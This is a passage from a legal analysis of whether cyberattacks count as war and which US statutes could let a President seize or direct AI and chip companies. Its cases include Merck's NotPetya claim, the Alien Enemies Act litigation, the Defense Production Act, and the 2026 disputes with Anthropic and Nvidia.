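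Congress did not define "attacks" in section 1642, but it included attempts to influence American elections, so the word must cover more than physical destruction. A President could probably use Volt Typhoon to make the required finding about China. He would then have clear authority to pursue the hackers in networks abroad, but no control over an American AI company, even one whose systems the hackers had entered. The section's only clause on private companies lets the Secretary arrange to share information about threats with them "on a voluntary basis".

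Section 394 is not expressly limited to foreign networks, but it governs what the armed forces may do and imposes no duties on companies. Congress used its broadest language in section 1636 of the 2019 act, which makes it national policy to use "all instruments of national power" against serious cyberattacks, including those that threaten the industrial base the military relies on. That policy concerns instruments the government already had. A President's lawyers could quote the phrase to defend taking over an AI company, but he would still need another law giving him power over the company.

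Chesney, in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, calls section 1642 a "belt-and-suspenders" provision. In his view, Congress removed any doubt that the President could order such operations, but did not concede that the doubt was justified. An operation outside the section is therefore not automatically unlawful. This makes it harder to read section 1642 as an implied limit on the President, as the Supreme Court read the French trade law in *Little v. Barreme*. Chesney is persuasive about operations abroad, but he was not writing about seizing property at home, where the steel case would still be the main precedent.

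### Whether hacking is an exercise of war powers

In *Cyberattacks and the Constitution*, the law professor Matthew Waxman doubts that war powers have much to do with most cyber operations. He defines a cyberattack as the use of computer code to disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate computers or the information on them, and excludes operations that only gather information or map a network for later use. By that definition, the Volt Typhoon activity that officials have described would not yet count as an attack.

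Waxman starts from the reasons for giving Congress control over war, including that no single person should be able to risk American lives and that the country should deliberate before doing something likely to provoke a violent response. A military hacker working in Maryland is in almost no physical danger. Waxman also cites crisis simulations suggesting that destructive cyberattacks create less pressure to retaliate than conventional attacks with similar effects. In 2019 the United States reportedly chose to hit Iranian military computers instead of launching missiles, partly because it expected less escalation. He accepts that hacking can still provoke its target, but so can economic sanctions, which are not generally treated as an exercise of war powers.

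Waxman would classify each operation by what it most resembles. Wiping the computers that Iran used to target ships was like other military activity short of fighting, such as training British pilots at American bases in 1941, which Robert Jackson approved as Attorney General. Briefly shutting down a network to prove that one can is closer to sending a warship as a threat. Secret sabotage resembles older intelligence operations. Interfering with data that crosses borders might count as regulating foreign commerce, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. Waxman thinks these comparisons give Congress more ways to control the President than a vote for or against a war would.

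His account has a weakness that he partly concedes. Voters and most members of Congress may never learn of operations this hard to see, so the political checks on a President work badly.

Jensen worries more about the same facts. He thinks Congress had people fighting on a battlefield in mind when it chose the words "armed forces" and "hostilities" for the War Powers Resolution. His main example is Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed almost 1,000 centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. If American aircraft had destroyed the same machines, members of Congress would surely have raised the Resolution. But as far as anyone knows, no soldier entered Iran, and neither President Bush nor President Obama notified Congress of hostilities.

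The Pentagon had already taken a similar view in 2011, when it told Congress that cyber operations "might not include the introduction of armed forces personnel" into an area of hostilities. Jensen wanted Congress to extend the War Powers Resolution to cover military supplies and capabilities, and violations of another country's sovereignty. This extension would be unnecessary if the existing text clearly covered a cyberattack on a centrifuge.

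Chesney reaches a similar conclusion from OLC's test for war. He thinks cyber operations alone will almost never meet it, because it gives so much weight to the danger to American troops. An operation that left a large population without electricity for a long time might be an exception, but he is unsure. He also warns that the test relies on an increasingly dated picture of war, since the United States can now do a great deal of damage without exposing anyone to return fire.

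All three were writing mainly about American operations against other countries, and some of their reasons change when the United States is the target. Chinese hackers who shut off the power to an American hospital would put patients' lives at risk, even if the hackers themselves were safe. A President also has more authority to repel an attack than to start one. Waxman's argument is therefore not enough to establish that a cyberattack on American infrastructure is not war, because that depends on what the attack does.

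### Comparing the damage with a physical attack

Lawyers usually judge a cyber operation by its effects, treating it like a physical attack if it does similar damage. The United States takes this approach in international law, where it claims a right to answer some cyberattacks with military force. Waxman agrees with the approach in that context, and gives the examples of a nuclear meltdown and a plane crash. Congress used similar language in section 1636, which covers cyber operations intended to have effects comparable to those of an armed attack, "individually or in aggregate".

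If hackers destroyed a large region's transformers and cut off its electricity for weeks, patients would die and water pumps would stop, much as if someone had bombed the same equipment. Under the effects-based test this would be an armed attack, and the *Prize Cases* suggest that the President could resist it with force before Congress acted. If the hackers instead cut the power for two hours and the equipment survived, the damage would be closer to that of a bad storm than to that of an armed attack.

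There is no agreed number of hours or customers at which an outage becomes an attack. Waxman thinks even a temporary loss of a major grid might qualify as one under international law, because the harm would be widespread. Justice Nelson's objection in the *Prize Cases* to counting soldiers applies equally to counting homes without power.

Data theft is an easier case. If the hackers copied an AI company's most valuable model, the company would still have the original, its machines would keep running, and nobody would be hurt. The physical equivalent is a spy with a camera, and Waxman places operations designed only to collect information under intelligence powers. The theft might affect the balance of power much more than a two-hour blackout, but the test measures only the damage an operation does, not the advantage the thief gains. If that advantage counted, successful espionage could routinely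 be war, and the Soviet theft of atomic bomb secrets would have been an attack on the United States.

The test is harder to apply to Volt Typhoon, because access that nobody has used has no destructive effects to compare. If a President found a foreign agent's bomb under a bridge, he would have it removed before it exploded, and he could arguably use force if he had good reason to think an attack was about to begin. The same argument would support using force against Volt Typhoon only if an attack were imminent, and officials have described its intrusions as preparation for a conflict that may never come.

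A cyberattack that counted as an armed attack under international law would not automatically be a war under the Constitution. Waxman notes that the United Nations Charter mainly aims to keep peace between countries, while American war powers also exist to keep the military under domestic control. Even if a Chinese cyberattack did count as war, that would mainly affect how the President could respond to China. Under the steel case, it would not by itself let him seize an AI company.

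### Merck and the meaning of "warlike"

In a dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers, a New Jersey court had to decide whether a destructive cyberattack was "hostile or warlike". On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through Merck's computers. Someone had tampered with updates to an accounting program that companies used to send tax data to the Ukrainian government, and Merck's server in Ukraine had downloaded them automatically. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of the company's machines within ninety seconds and more than 40,000 in all, scrambling their data and making the machines unusable. The attack disrupted Merck's manufacturing, research and sales. Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*.

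Merck's policies covered "all risks" of physical damage and treated corrupted data as physical damage. But they excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. The insurers' consultant concluded that people working for Russia had very likely carried out the attack, and most outside observers agree. The insurers argued that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will.

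In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division ruled for Merck. Many insurers had already settled, leaving about $699 million of coverage in dispute. The court held that the war exclusion required military action. An attack on a civilian accounting company and its civilian customers did not qualify, whoever was behind it, so the court did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible.

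The judges in *Merck* found support in older insurance cases. In 1953 another New Jersey court had held that Korea was a war for the purposes of a soldier's policy. It rejected the Pennsylvania ruling in *Beley* and took "war" in a private contract to mean "actual hostilities between the armed forces" of two or more nations. When a military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon during the Vietnam War and burned it, a federal court applied the war exclusion. But when two ships in a wartime convoy collided because of bad navigation, a court held that their war-risk insurance did not cover the loss, even though they were in the convoy only because of the war. The *Merck* judges concluded that courts had never applied exclusions like the one before them outside a clear war or concerted military action.

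New Jersey courts have therefore recognized a war without a formal declaration, but declined to classify enormous damage without fighting as warlike action. This seems to support the case against treating a cyber campaign as a war, especially since the exclusion covered hostile action in peacetime as well as war. Law professors and former government lawyers told the court that "war" and "hostilities" had long meant armed force between rival states, and that the American government had been careful not to widen those terms.

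Even so, the ruling is weak evidence about war in the constitutional sense. Courts read insurance exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts in the customer's favor, partly because the insurer wrote the policy and could have been clearer. The insurers also had to prove that the exclusion applied. Judges have no similar rule for resolving doubts against a President about whether a war exists, and the *Prize Cases* suggest they might defer to him about the scale of an attack. The exclusion's purpose also matters, as it did in the Korean insurance cases, and insurers exclude war because its risks are too hard to price.

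The facts also limit the decision. Merck was a bystander to an attack that began at a Ukrainian software company, and the court declined to say which other cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. Hackers disabling an air base's computers during an invasion would be a very different case. The court described NotPetya as wholly outside any armed conflict, which is debatable because Russian-backed forces were fighting Ukraine's army in 2017.

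Insurers responded by proposing new wording for their war exclusions, which K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) discusses. If a future policy plainly excludes hacking by foreign governments, a court could rule for the insurer on the same facts without changing the President's powers.

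## The Alien Enemies Act in 2025 and 2026: a wartime law used without a war

Congress passed the Alien Enemies Act in 1798, during the naval conflict with France, to let the President detain and remove the nationals of a hostile country. On 14 March 2025 President Trump used it against Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison. The United States was not at war with Venezuela, and he accused the gang mostly of crimes. The lawsuits that followed tested whether hostile conduct by a foreign government can trigger a wartime statute when no army is involved.

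### The 1798 text and the proclamation

The act applies when the United States is in a "declared war" with a foreign nation or government, or when one has "perpetrated, attempted, or threatened" an "invasion or predatory incursion" against American territory. In either case the President must publicly proclaim the event. He may then detain and remove any citizen or subject of the hostile country who is at least 14 and has not become an American citizen. The government does not have to show that the person has done anything wrong.

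Presidents had previously used the act only during the War of 1812 and the two world wars, according to *W.M.M. v. Trump*, a case summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed briefs against the government. Congress declared war in all three conflicts.

Trump relied on the second situation. His proclamation described Venezuela as a "hybrid criminal state" in which the gang and Nicolás Maduro's government had become intertwined. It accused the gang of mass illegal migration, of using drug trafficking as a weapon, and of "irregular warfare", partly at the Maduro government's direction. The law professor Steve Vladeck notes that the administration's own intelligence agencies had rejected the factual basis for these claims. On 15 March the administration sent 251 Venezuelans, without a hearing, to a maximum-security prison in El Salvador, where they spent four months.

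### Two procedural rulings by the Supreme Court

A federal judge in Washington, James Boasberg, ordered a stop to the removals, but the government did not turn back the planes already in the air. On 7 April the Supreme Court voted 5–4 in *Trump v. J.G.G.* to lift his orders. It held that detainees had to use habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, and had to file in the district where the government was holding them.

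The justices required the government to give each detainee enough notice to go to court before it removed him, but they did not decide whether the proclamation was lawful. They also repeated a rule from *Ludecke v. Watkins*, the 1948 case on removing a German national, that judges may review "questions of interpretation and constitutionality" under the act and whether a particular person is an alien enemy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that all nine justices agreed that judicial review was available.

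Less than two weeks later, the government appeared about to remove a group of Venezuelans from northern Texas without that notice. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 19 April, the Court ordered it not to, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissenting. In a fuller opinion on 16 May, *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, the Court held that roughly 24 hours' notice, with no information about how to contest the removal, was inadequate. It sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, to decide how much notice the men should get and whether the act authorized their removal. Meanwhile, the government could still remove them under other laws.

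These rulings gave every detainee a chance to be heard by a judge, but they left open whether that judge could reject the President's claim that there was an invasion.

### The panel accepts the facts and rejects the label

In *W.M.M. v. Trump*, a Fifth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 on 2 September 2025 that the act probably did not authorize the removals. Writing for the majority, Judge Leslie Southwick (2025) held that a court must accept what the President says has happened, including who directed it. He therefore treated as conclusive Trump's finding that Maduro was directing the gang in the United States, which the detainees disputed. But he thought judges should decide whether those facts amounted to an "invasion" or a "predatory incursion", because that was a question about the meaning of a statute. He reasoned that if *Ludecke* lets courts interpret the act, it must also let them apply their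 interpretation, since an interpretation they could not apply would be of only academic interest.

Southwick defined an invasion as an act of war in which a military force enters the country with hostile intent, under the direction of another nation. He found "predatory incursion" harder to define, so he looked at how people used the phrase around 1798. George Washington had used it for British raids during the Revolution. In June 1798 Secretary of State Timothy Pickering contrasted small French incursions, which the militia could probably repel, with an invasion by "a powerful army of veterans". President John Tyler later used the phrase for Mexican attacks on Texas, including one in which a general led 1,400 troops to San Antonio and went home after a few days. Southwick concluded from these examples that a predatory incursion could be smaller than an invasion and have different aims, but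 still required armed forces of some size and cohesion.

A second law from the same summer supported this reading. The Alien Friends Act, which expired in 1800, had let the President expel any foreigner he considered dangerous, even one from a friendly country. Southwick thought that law would have covered what Trump described. Congress had written the Alien Enemies Act, which was still in force, to deal with hostile nations.

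He then went through the proclamation finding by finding. A country that encourages its people to migrate illegally, he reasoned, is not sending an organized, armed force. An enemy in 1798 could have tried to sicken Americans with harmful substances, but that would not have been an incursion either. The phrase "irregular warfare" did not help the government because the proclamation never defined it. The government had also filed an FBI assessment predicting, with medium confidence, that some Venezuelan officials would use gang members to threaten, abduct and kill Maduro's critics in the United States. Southwick gave the assessment no weight at this stage, partly because the President had not made that finding.

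The government won on two other points. During the appeal it had lengthened its notice to detainees to seven days, and a different 2–1 majority found that sufficient on the limited record. Judge Irma Ramirez, who had joined Southwick on the meaning of the act, thought the detainees needed at least 21 days. Southwick also had to assume that Maduro directed the gang, and he held that this would have satisfied the requirement of a "foreign nation or government", because a hostile government did not have to use its own troops. France had used privateers in the 1790s, and Britain had hired German soldiers to fight the American Revolution.

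The finding about Maduro was soon hard to reconcile with the administration's defense of the boat strikes that began that September. To remove Tren de Aragua's members under the Act, Trump needed the gang to be acting for Venezuela. But the Constitutional Accountability Center points out that when he defended the strikes, he told Congress the gang was a non-state group in an armed conflict with the United States.

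Reason's *The 5th Circuit Rejects Trump's Invocation of the Alien Enemies Act* notes that Fernando Rodriguez, a district judge appointed by Trump, had also rejected the proclamation. Because judges appointed by different presidents agreed, their reading of the Act is harder to dismiss as partisan.

### Oldham's case for leaving the decision to the President

Judge Andrew Oldham filed a long dissent. He argued that whether an invasion is under way or threatened is a political judgment, and that a President's answer binds the courts. He wrote that no court had second-guessed a President's use of the act in 227 years.

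Oldham began with *Ludecke*, in which the Supreme Court refused to decide for itself whether the war was over because judges had "neither technical competence nor official responsibility" for such matters. Other judges had read this as a rule about when a war ends, which left courts free to ask whether one had begun. Oldham found that distinction baffling. He saw no reason to think that judges who aren't competent to decide whether a danger has passed are competent to decide whether it has arrived. He also denied that the case was only about declared wars. The government had arrested Ludecke on 8 December 1941, after Roosevelt proclaimed a threatened German invasion but three days before Congress declared war on Germany.

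Oldham's best precedent is probably *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Jacob Mott refused to serve when President Madison called out the militia in the War of 1812. The law let the president do this if there was an invasion or "imminent danger of invasion", which is close to the wording of the 1798 act. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the authority to decide whether the danger existed "belongs exclusively to the President". It reasoned that the president's evidence might fall short of strict proof and might need to stay secret. Oldham added that, as far as he knew, no judge in the Venezuelan cases had received an intelligence briefing. He found the same deference in *Luther v. Borden*, which concerned a rebellion in Rhode Island, and in the *Prize Cases*, where the Court called Lincoln's blockade conclusive evidence of war.

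The Supreme Court deferred most to the executive in *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932). The governor of Texas had declared an insurrection because oil producers were pumping more than state regulators allowed, and he sent in troops to enforce the limits. Oldham thought it absurd to call this an insurrection, but the Court still treated the governor's decision that he needed military help as conclusive.

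Oldham's argument relies heavily on the word "threatened." Deciding whether an attack is coming requires predicting what a foreign government will do, and presidents have diplomats and intelligence agencies to help them do so. Oldham also thought a president should not have to set out his reasons in a proclamation as a plaintiff would in a contract dispute.

Southwick answered most of these arguments. The militia law repeatedly gave the President power to act "as he may judge" necessary, but the 1798 act has no such phrase. Calling out troops against an attack is also more urgent than deciding whether to expel people who live in the country. In *Sterling*, the Court went on to block the governor's actions against the oil producers. Ludecke was fighting a removal order issued after Congress had declared war, so his arrest in 1941 is weak evidence about undeclared conflicts.

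Oldham narrowed the disagreement by accepting that courts still decide what "invasion" means, so a President could not apply the word to double parking. He wanted courts to defer only when the President applies it to complicated facts. But a judge who rejects double parking has to compare an event with a definition, as Southwick did with drugs and migration. Oldham's argument is stronger when the events are close to the definition, such as a border clash whose scale is in dispute. It is hard to see why it should prevail when, even on the President's own account, no organized armed force has entered or is about to enter the country.

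On another question, Oldham apparently went further than the Supreme Court allows. Kudrin and Thomas (2025), in *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals*, observe that he would have denied the detainees a hearing on whether they belonged to the gang, which seems to conflict with *J.G.G.*

### How the case ended

The government asked all the judges of the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case instead of asking the Supreme Court to review the panel's ruling at once. The court agreed on 30 September 2025. Its order in *W.M.M. v. Trump* (2025) vacated the panel's opinion, so the opinion no longer binds anyone. Southwick dissented because rehearing would delay a final answer, which only the Supreme Court could give.

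Nearly eleven months later, on 13 August 2026, the full court dismissed the appeal. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) explained in *W.M.M. v. Trump* that the appeal was moot because the government had by then removed all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law. An injunction against removing them under the 1798 act could no longer help them. The detainees' lawyers offered five replacements, but the court declined to add them on appeal and left the district court free to do so. There is now no binding appellate ruling on whether the proclamation was lawful.

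Two judges defended it. Oldham referred readers to his earlier dissent. Judge James Ho agreed that the case was moot but would have ruled for the President anyway. He argued that the power to resist an invasion must include the power to decide that one exists. Courts do not ask whether Congress was right to declare a war, and Ho thought they should treat a President's proclamation of invasion the same way, especially since the act names the President and never mentions Congress.

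Ho's comparison overlooks a difference in the text. A declaration of war is a legal act that a judge can confirm by checking that Congress passed it, whereas an invasion is an event. The 1798 act requires both an invasion or incursion and a proclamation of it, and the first requirement would be pointless if the proclamation proved the invasion. Ho acknowledged that his rule would settle any number of other disputes that depend on a state of invasion, including disputes over illegal immigration in general.

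Vladeck sees the dismissal as the end of a serious defeat for the administration. As far as the public record shows, it has removed nobody under the act since 15 March 2025, which he credits to the Supreme Court's insistence on notice and hearings. He thinks the government avoided the Supreme Court because it expected to lose. This is an inference about motive, but court orders were blocking the removals, so a government confident of winning had good reason to seek a quick ruling. Vladeck also warns that when the government loses in scattered district courts and avoids a final appeal, it can use the same theory again elsewhere.

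### Chinese hackers and the AI companies

If a President proclaimed that Chinese hackers were carrying out a predatory incursion, under the panel's approach he would not have to prove in court that Beijing was directing them, which is often the hardest thing to show about a cyber operation. But even if Beijing were directing them, the hacking would not qualify without armed force or something comparable to it.

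Southwick accepted that modern methods might qualify, and he mentioned using computers "to disrupt or even cripple an enemy" as a way that countries can now harm each other. But he insisted that any such method must resemble an invasion or incursion as people understood those words in 1798. Stealing an AI company's model would almost certainly fail that test, because governments already used spies to steal secrets in 1798 and nobody called it an incursion. Shutting down a region's electricity is a closer case, since the damage could resemble that of a raid, but an incursion meant that armed men entered the country, which a hacker in China does not do. If China simply trained a better model than any American company had, there would be no hostile act to compare with an invasion or incursion.

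Oldham and Ho would probably not let a court make these comparisons, at least for hacking, and the Supreme Court has not decided who is right. If their view prevailed, a President could use the act against Chinese citizens in the United States. An AI company might then lose Chinese researchers, which could hurt it badly. Those researchers could include permanent residents, because Trump's proclamation exempted them but the statute does not. The threat of removing researchers could also give the President leverage over the company.

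But the act would not give him the company itself, because it does not cover factories, data centers or American employees. Oldham drew that line himself when he explained *Sterling*, writing that the President could wage war in Korea but that this did not entitle him to take the steel mills from their owners. So even the judge most willing to accept a President's word that the country is under attack would still ask what law lets the President take private property in response.

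## Laws that apply before any fighting, and the 2026 threats to use them on AI and chip companies

Several statutes give presidents power over private facilities even when there is no fighting. Three let a President take control of communications equipment or factories when war threatens or a supplier has failed to fill a military order. A fourth, the Defense Production Act, is better known because presidents use it often, but it contains no general power to take over a company. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against one AI company and, according to a report it denies, discussed using the act to pressure a chip company.

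### A proclaimed threat of war

Section 606 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code is titled "War powers of President", but only part of it requires a war. During a war, the President can order phone companies and other carriers to give priority to essential defense messages. He can take over radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or some other national emergency. For wire communications, he must proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". He may then close any "facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment, or let a government department use and control it.

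The company need not have refused an order or done anything wrong. The government must pay for the use of its property, and an owner who rejects the amount offered receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more. Control of wire facilities must end within six months after the war or threat ends. The law also lets Congress end that control sooner by concurrent resolution, but after *INS v. Chadha* that provision probably has no legal effect.

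Congress added the wire provision in January 1942, presumably with telephone and telegraph lines in mind. A data center that answers customers' questions over fiber-optic cables might count as a wire communication facility. A center that only trains models fits less easily because sending messages is a minor part of its work. Even if the section applied, it would give the President the use of buildings and equipment but would not oblige the company's engineers to keep working on its models.

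The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania calls the section "little used and largely forgotten". The JURIST commentary *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) warns that a President could use it in wartime or a national emergency without asking Congress. That is true of radio, but Congress left "other national emergency" out of the wire provision, so a threat of war must mean more than an emergency. A President could not take over wire facilities just by declaring an emergency over Chinese AI.

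The President decides first, because the power begins with his proclamation. In *Martin v. Mott*, the Supreme Court held that the President alone decides whether an invasion is imminent, and his lawyers would ask for the same deference here. A company would probably ask the court to follow the Fifth Circuit panel in the Venezuelan cases, which accepted the President's facts but decided for itself whether they fit the statute.

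The President has a better argument under section 606 than he had under the Alien Enemies Act. That act requires an invasion or incursion as well as a proclamation, whereas section 606 depends on a proclamation that a threat of war exists. Judging a threat also means predicting what another government will do. But a judge could still ask whether the President had described a threat of war. If his proclamation mentioned only China's better models and growing number of data centers, it would describe a competitor rather than a threat of war.

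### Military orders and the seizure of plants

The law on taking over factories, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, remains in force as section 4882 of Title 10. It was section 2538 until January 2022. The President may order necessary products from any person or manufacturing industry "in time of war or when war is imminent". He can order anything the company usually makes or is capable of making, and the company must put his order ahead of its other work.

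If the owner refuses to give the order priority, to make what the government ordered, or to sell it at a price the government considers reasonable, the President may take immediate possession of the plant. This power covers plants that make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", and plants the government could readily convert to make them. The government pays a fair rental. Anyone who fails to comply can go to prison for up to three years. A company can keep its plant by obeying, and the main purpose of the seizure power may be to get companies to obey.

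Section 4882 requires no proclamation and leaves open who decides that war is imminent. Courts would probably give the President's judgment considerable weight, as the Supreme Court did in *Martin v. Mott*. But "imminent" is stricter than "threat". A war over Taiwan could be a threat for ten years and imminent only in the last few weeks. An official's belief that the AI race will someday end in war does not show that war is imminent.

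However, the war does not have to be with China, because neither section 606 nor section 4882 limits the President to companies connected with the enemy. The United States fought Iran during much of 2026, and a President could cite that war when ordering military AI from a company he cared about mainly because of China.

To argue that the Iran conflict counts as a war, the President's lawyers would have to explain why he told Congress in May that the hostilities had terminated. They would also have to address court decisions that interpreted "war" in a statute to mean a declared war. That argument would still be easier to make than the argument that an AI race is itself a war, because some judges treated the undeclared fighting in Korea as a "time of war".

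The President can use section 3816 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*Utilization of industry*), part of the Military Selective Service Act, without a war or the prospect of one. He must first determine that prompt delivery of certain articles or materials is in the interest of national security. He may then place a compulsory order with any company that can produce them. If the company "refuses or fails" to fill the order as required, even if it tried, he may take possession of its plant, mine or other facility and run it to produce what the government needs.

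The President can order only articles that Congress has already authorized the government to buy "exclusively for the use of the armed forces", or for the old Atomic Energy Commission. An AI model sold to the public would not obviously qualify, though a special military version might if Congress had approved the purchase. For an order above $25 million, a small sum for a leading AI company, the President must also notify the armed services committees and wait through 60 days of continuous session. Either chamber can block the order during that period, although this veto is also doubtful after *Chadha*.

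Both plant laws fit a chip factory better than an AI developer. To apply them to the developer of an AI model, a judge would have to accept that the trained model is a product, an article or a material and, for section 4882, that a data center is a manufacturing plant. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, would also be an awkward target because other companies manufacture its chips, mostly in Taiwan.

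The 1948 version of section 3816 had a special rule for steel that let the President take a producer's plants if the producer refused to set aside a required share of its output for military orders. Truman could not use this rule in 1952 because the steel companies had not refused such an order and the interruption came from a strike. These laws tie a seizure closely to the company's own conduct, so a President who wanted an AI company because it was valuable, and not because it had failed to deliver something, would have the same problem.

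### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act does not require a war, a threat of war or a declared emergency. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) quotes the Act's aim of meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". In 1950 Congress defined "national defense" as military and atomic energy operations. The definition now also covers energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, which can be "physical or cyber-based".

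Congress expanded the definition through legislation, adding energy production to the act in 1980. President Carter had called the energy crisis of the 1970s "the moral equivalent of war". His comparison may have helped persuade lawmakers, but it did not by itself change the law.

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the President can require a company to accept a government contract and perform it ahead of its other work when he considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He can also allocate materials, which means deciding who gets them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must first find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Title III provides loans, purchases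 and subsidies, and Title VII mostly contains definitions and administrative powers. The act no longer includes the procedure for taking property that Truman's lawyers found too cumbersome in 1952.

With a priority order, a President could make companies supply the Pentagon with chips or computing time before other customers. He could not use it to appoint a company's directors, take its shares or merge it with a rival. Priority orders are also an odd way to stop a dangerous AI system, because Congress designed them to get things made.

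Some of the act's other provisions come closer to regulation. In 2023 President Biden used its information-gathering power to require AI developers to report how they trained powerful models and who owned the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mehra identifies the section Biden probably relied on, but argues that he lacked authority for parts of his order because he stretched a law about producing tangible goods to address speculative future threats. Her reading fits the act's purpose. But presidents have also used the act for baby formula and fire hoses, and Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that it has become a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

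Presidents do not need to describe a very serious danger, either. On 11 June 2026 Trump found conditions "which may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* linked the finding to munitions. A President could write much the same sentence about a shortage of AI chips without mentioning war.

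A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would allow the President to give priority orders under Title I only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This might not restrain him much, since he can declare a national emergency himself.

Most of the act is also temporary. Congress had extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law moved the date to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). That law took effect in early September after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress had apparently not renewed the act by 5 December, so the power to issue priority orders was due to lapse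 within a week. The communications law and the two plant laws have no expiry date.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

In the last week of February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, an ultimatum to open its technology to unrestricted military use or risk losing its government contract. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) examines the other law the Pentagon might use. The Pentagon argued that it should be able to use the models for any lawful purpose, without a supplier deciding which military operations were acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI, and the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

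Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would discourage military contractors from doing business with it. The government thus punished Anthropic by cutting off business and did not force it to supply Claude. Amodei had pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that the company endangered it.

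The Defense Production Act might not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because a priority order mainly determines whose work comes first, and the dispute with Anthropic was about the terms on which the military could use Claude. The government could argue that a version without restrictions was just another product it needed. Anthropic could reply that Congress had not authorized the President to make a company design something it did not sell. Section 4882 would help the government more because it covers products a company is "capable of" producing, but it applies only in wartime or when war is imminent.

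### Trump's September statement and the pressure on Nvidia

By September Trump's view was that the government already had the authority it needed to deal with AI threats. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported that Trump cited the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws. Experts warned that nobody had tested these Cold War tools on the most advanced models. Trump was probably right that he could find a statute for many kinds of emergency, but it is less clear that one covers the emergency people worry about most, in which the government needs to shut down a company's model quickly. A priority order would not obviously do that, and section 606 would require him to proclaim a threat of war.

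Two months later, the Defense Production Act came up in a dispute over Nvidia's chief executive, which had little to do with production. Jensen Huang resigned from the post on 12 November over his personal conduct, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. The Washington Post then reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed pressing the board to take him back by threatening to use the act.

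The Pentagon told Newsweek that the discussions "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor his senior deputies had proposed using the law (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Nobody disputes that the administration took an interest. Trump said he had been in touch with the board and had "convinced them". Vice President JD Vance spoke privately with Huang and helped assure the directors that the administration did not see him as a security threat, according to press accounts in *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* (The Jerusalem Post).

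The act does not let a President choose a company's chief executive, but the reported plan would have applied pressure indirectly. An unnamed administration official told the Post that the government could force Nvidia to move production to military projects, which would have reduced its profits. If the report is accurate, officials considered using a power they had to get something they could not legally demand.

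A court could strike down a priority order that the government issued to punish a board. But Nvidia would have had to prove that motive while losing sales, and the government would probably have claimed military secrecy. Many boards would rather give in. So even a statute with firm limits can help a President get more than it allows, if a company decides that a lawsuit would cost more than doing what he wants.

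### Whether these laws make constitutional claims unnecessary

In the published accounts of these three episodes, officials cited contracts, the supply-chain label and statutes, and none claimed inherent war powers. This supports the view that a President with so many statutory powers has little reason to rely on the Constitution alone. Claiming power under a statute is safer in court, and a threat to use that power can succeed without litigation.

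Congress let the Defense Production Act, the President's main industrial law, lapse in the autumn of 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and it was not in effect during the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order to replace some of its provisions, as Mehra describes. In January 1991 he also delegated his power under the draft law to place compulsory orders, according to a note to section 3816 in the U.S. Code. If the Defense Production Act lapsed on 11 December 2026, a President could still use other statutes in a similar way.

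The opposing view is that a President will claim constitutional power when a statute doesn't give him all the authority he wants. In June 1941, for example, six months before the United States entered the Second World War, an official asked whether Roosevelt could control messages leaving the country. In the Justice Department's *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States* (1941), Assistant Solicitor General Charles Fahy found that section 606 let Roosevelt control radio stations in an emergency, but that no statute then gave him the same power over cables.

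Fahy concluded that Roosevelt could control them anyway, through the Army or Navy, if he considered it essential as commander in chief. Fahy still thought legislation was "desirable to put the matter beyond doubt". The precedent he cited, President Wilson's cable censorship of April 1917, was weak support for a peacetime power because Congress had already declared war.

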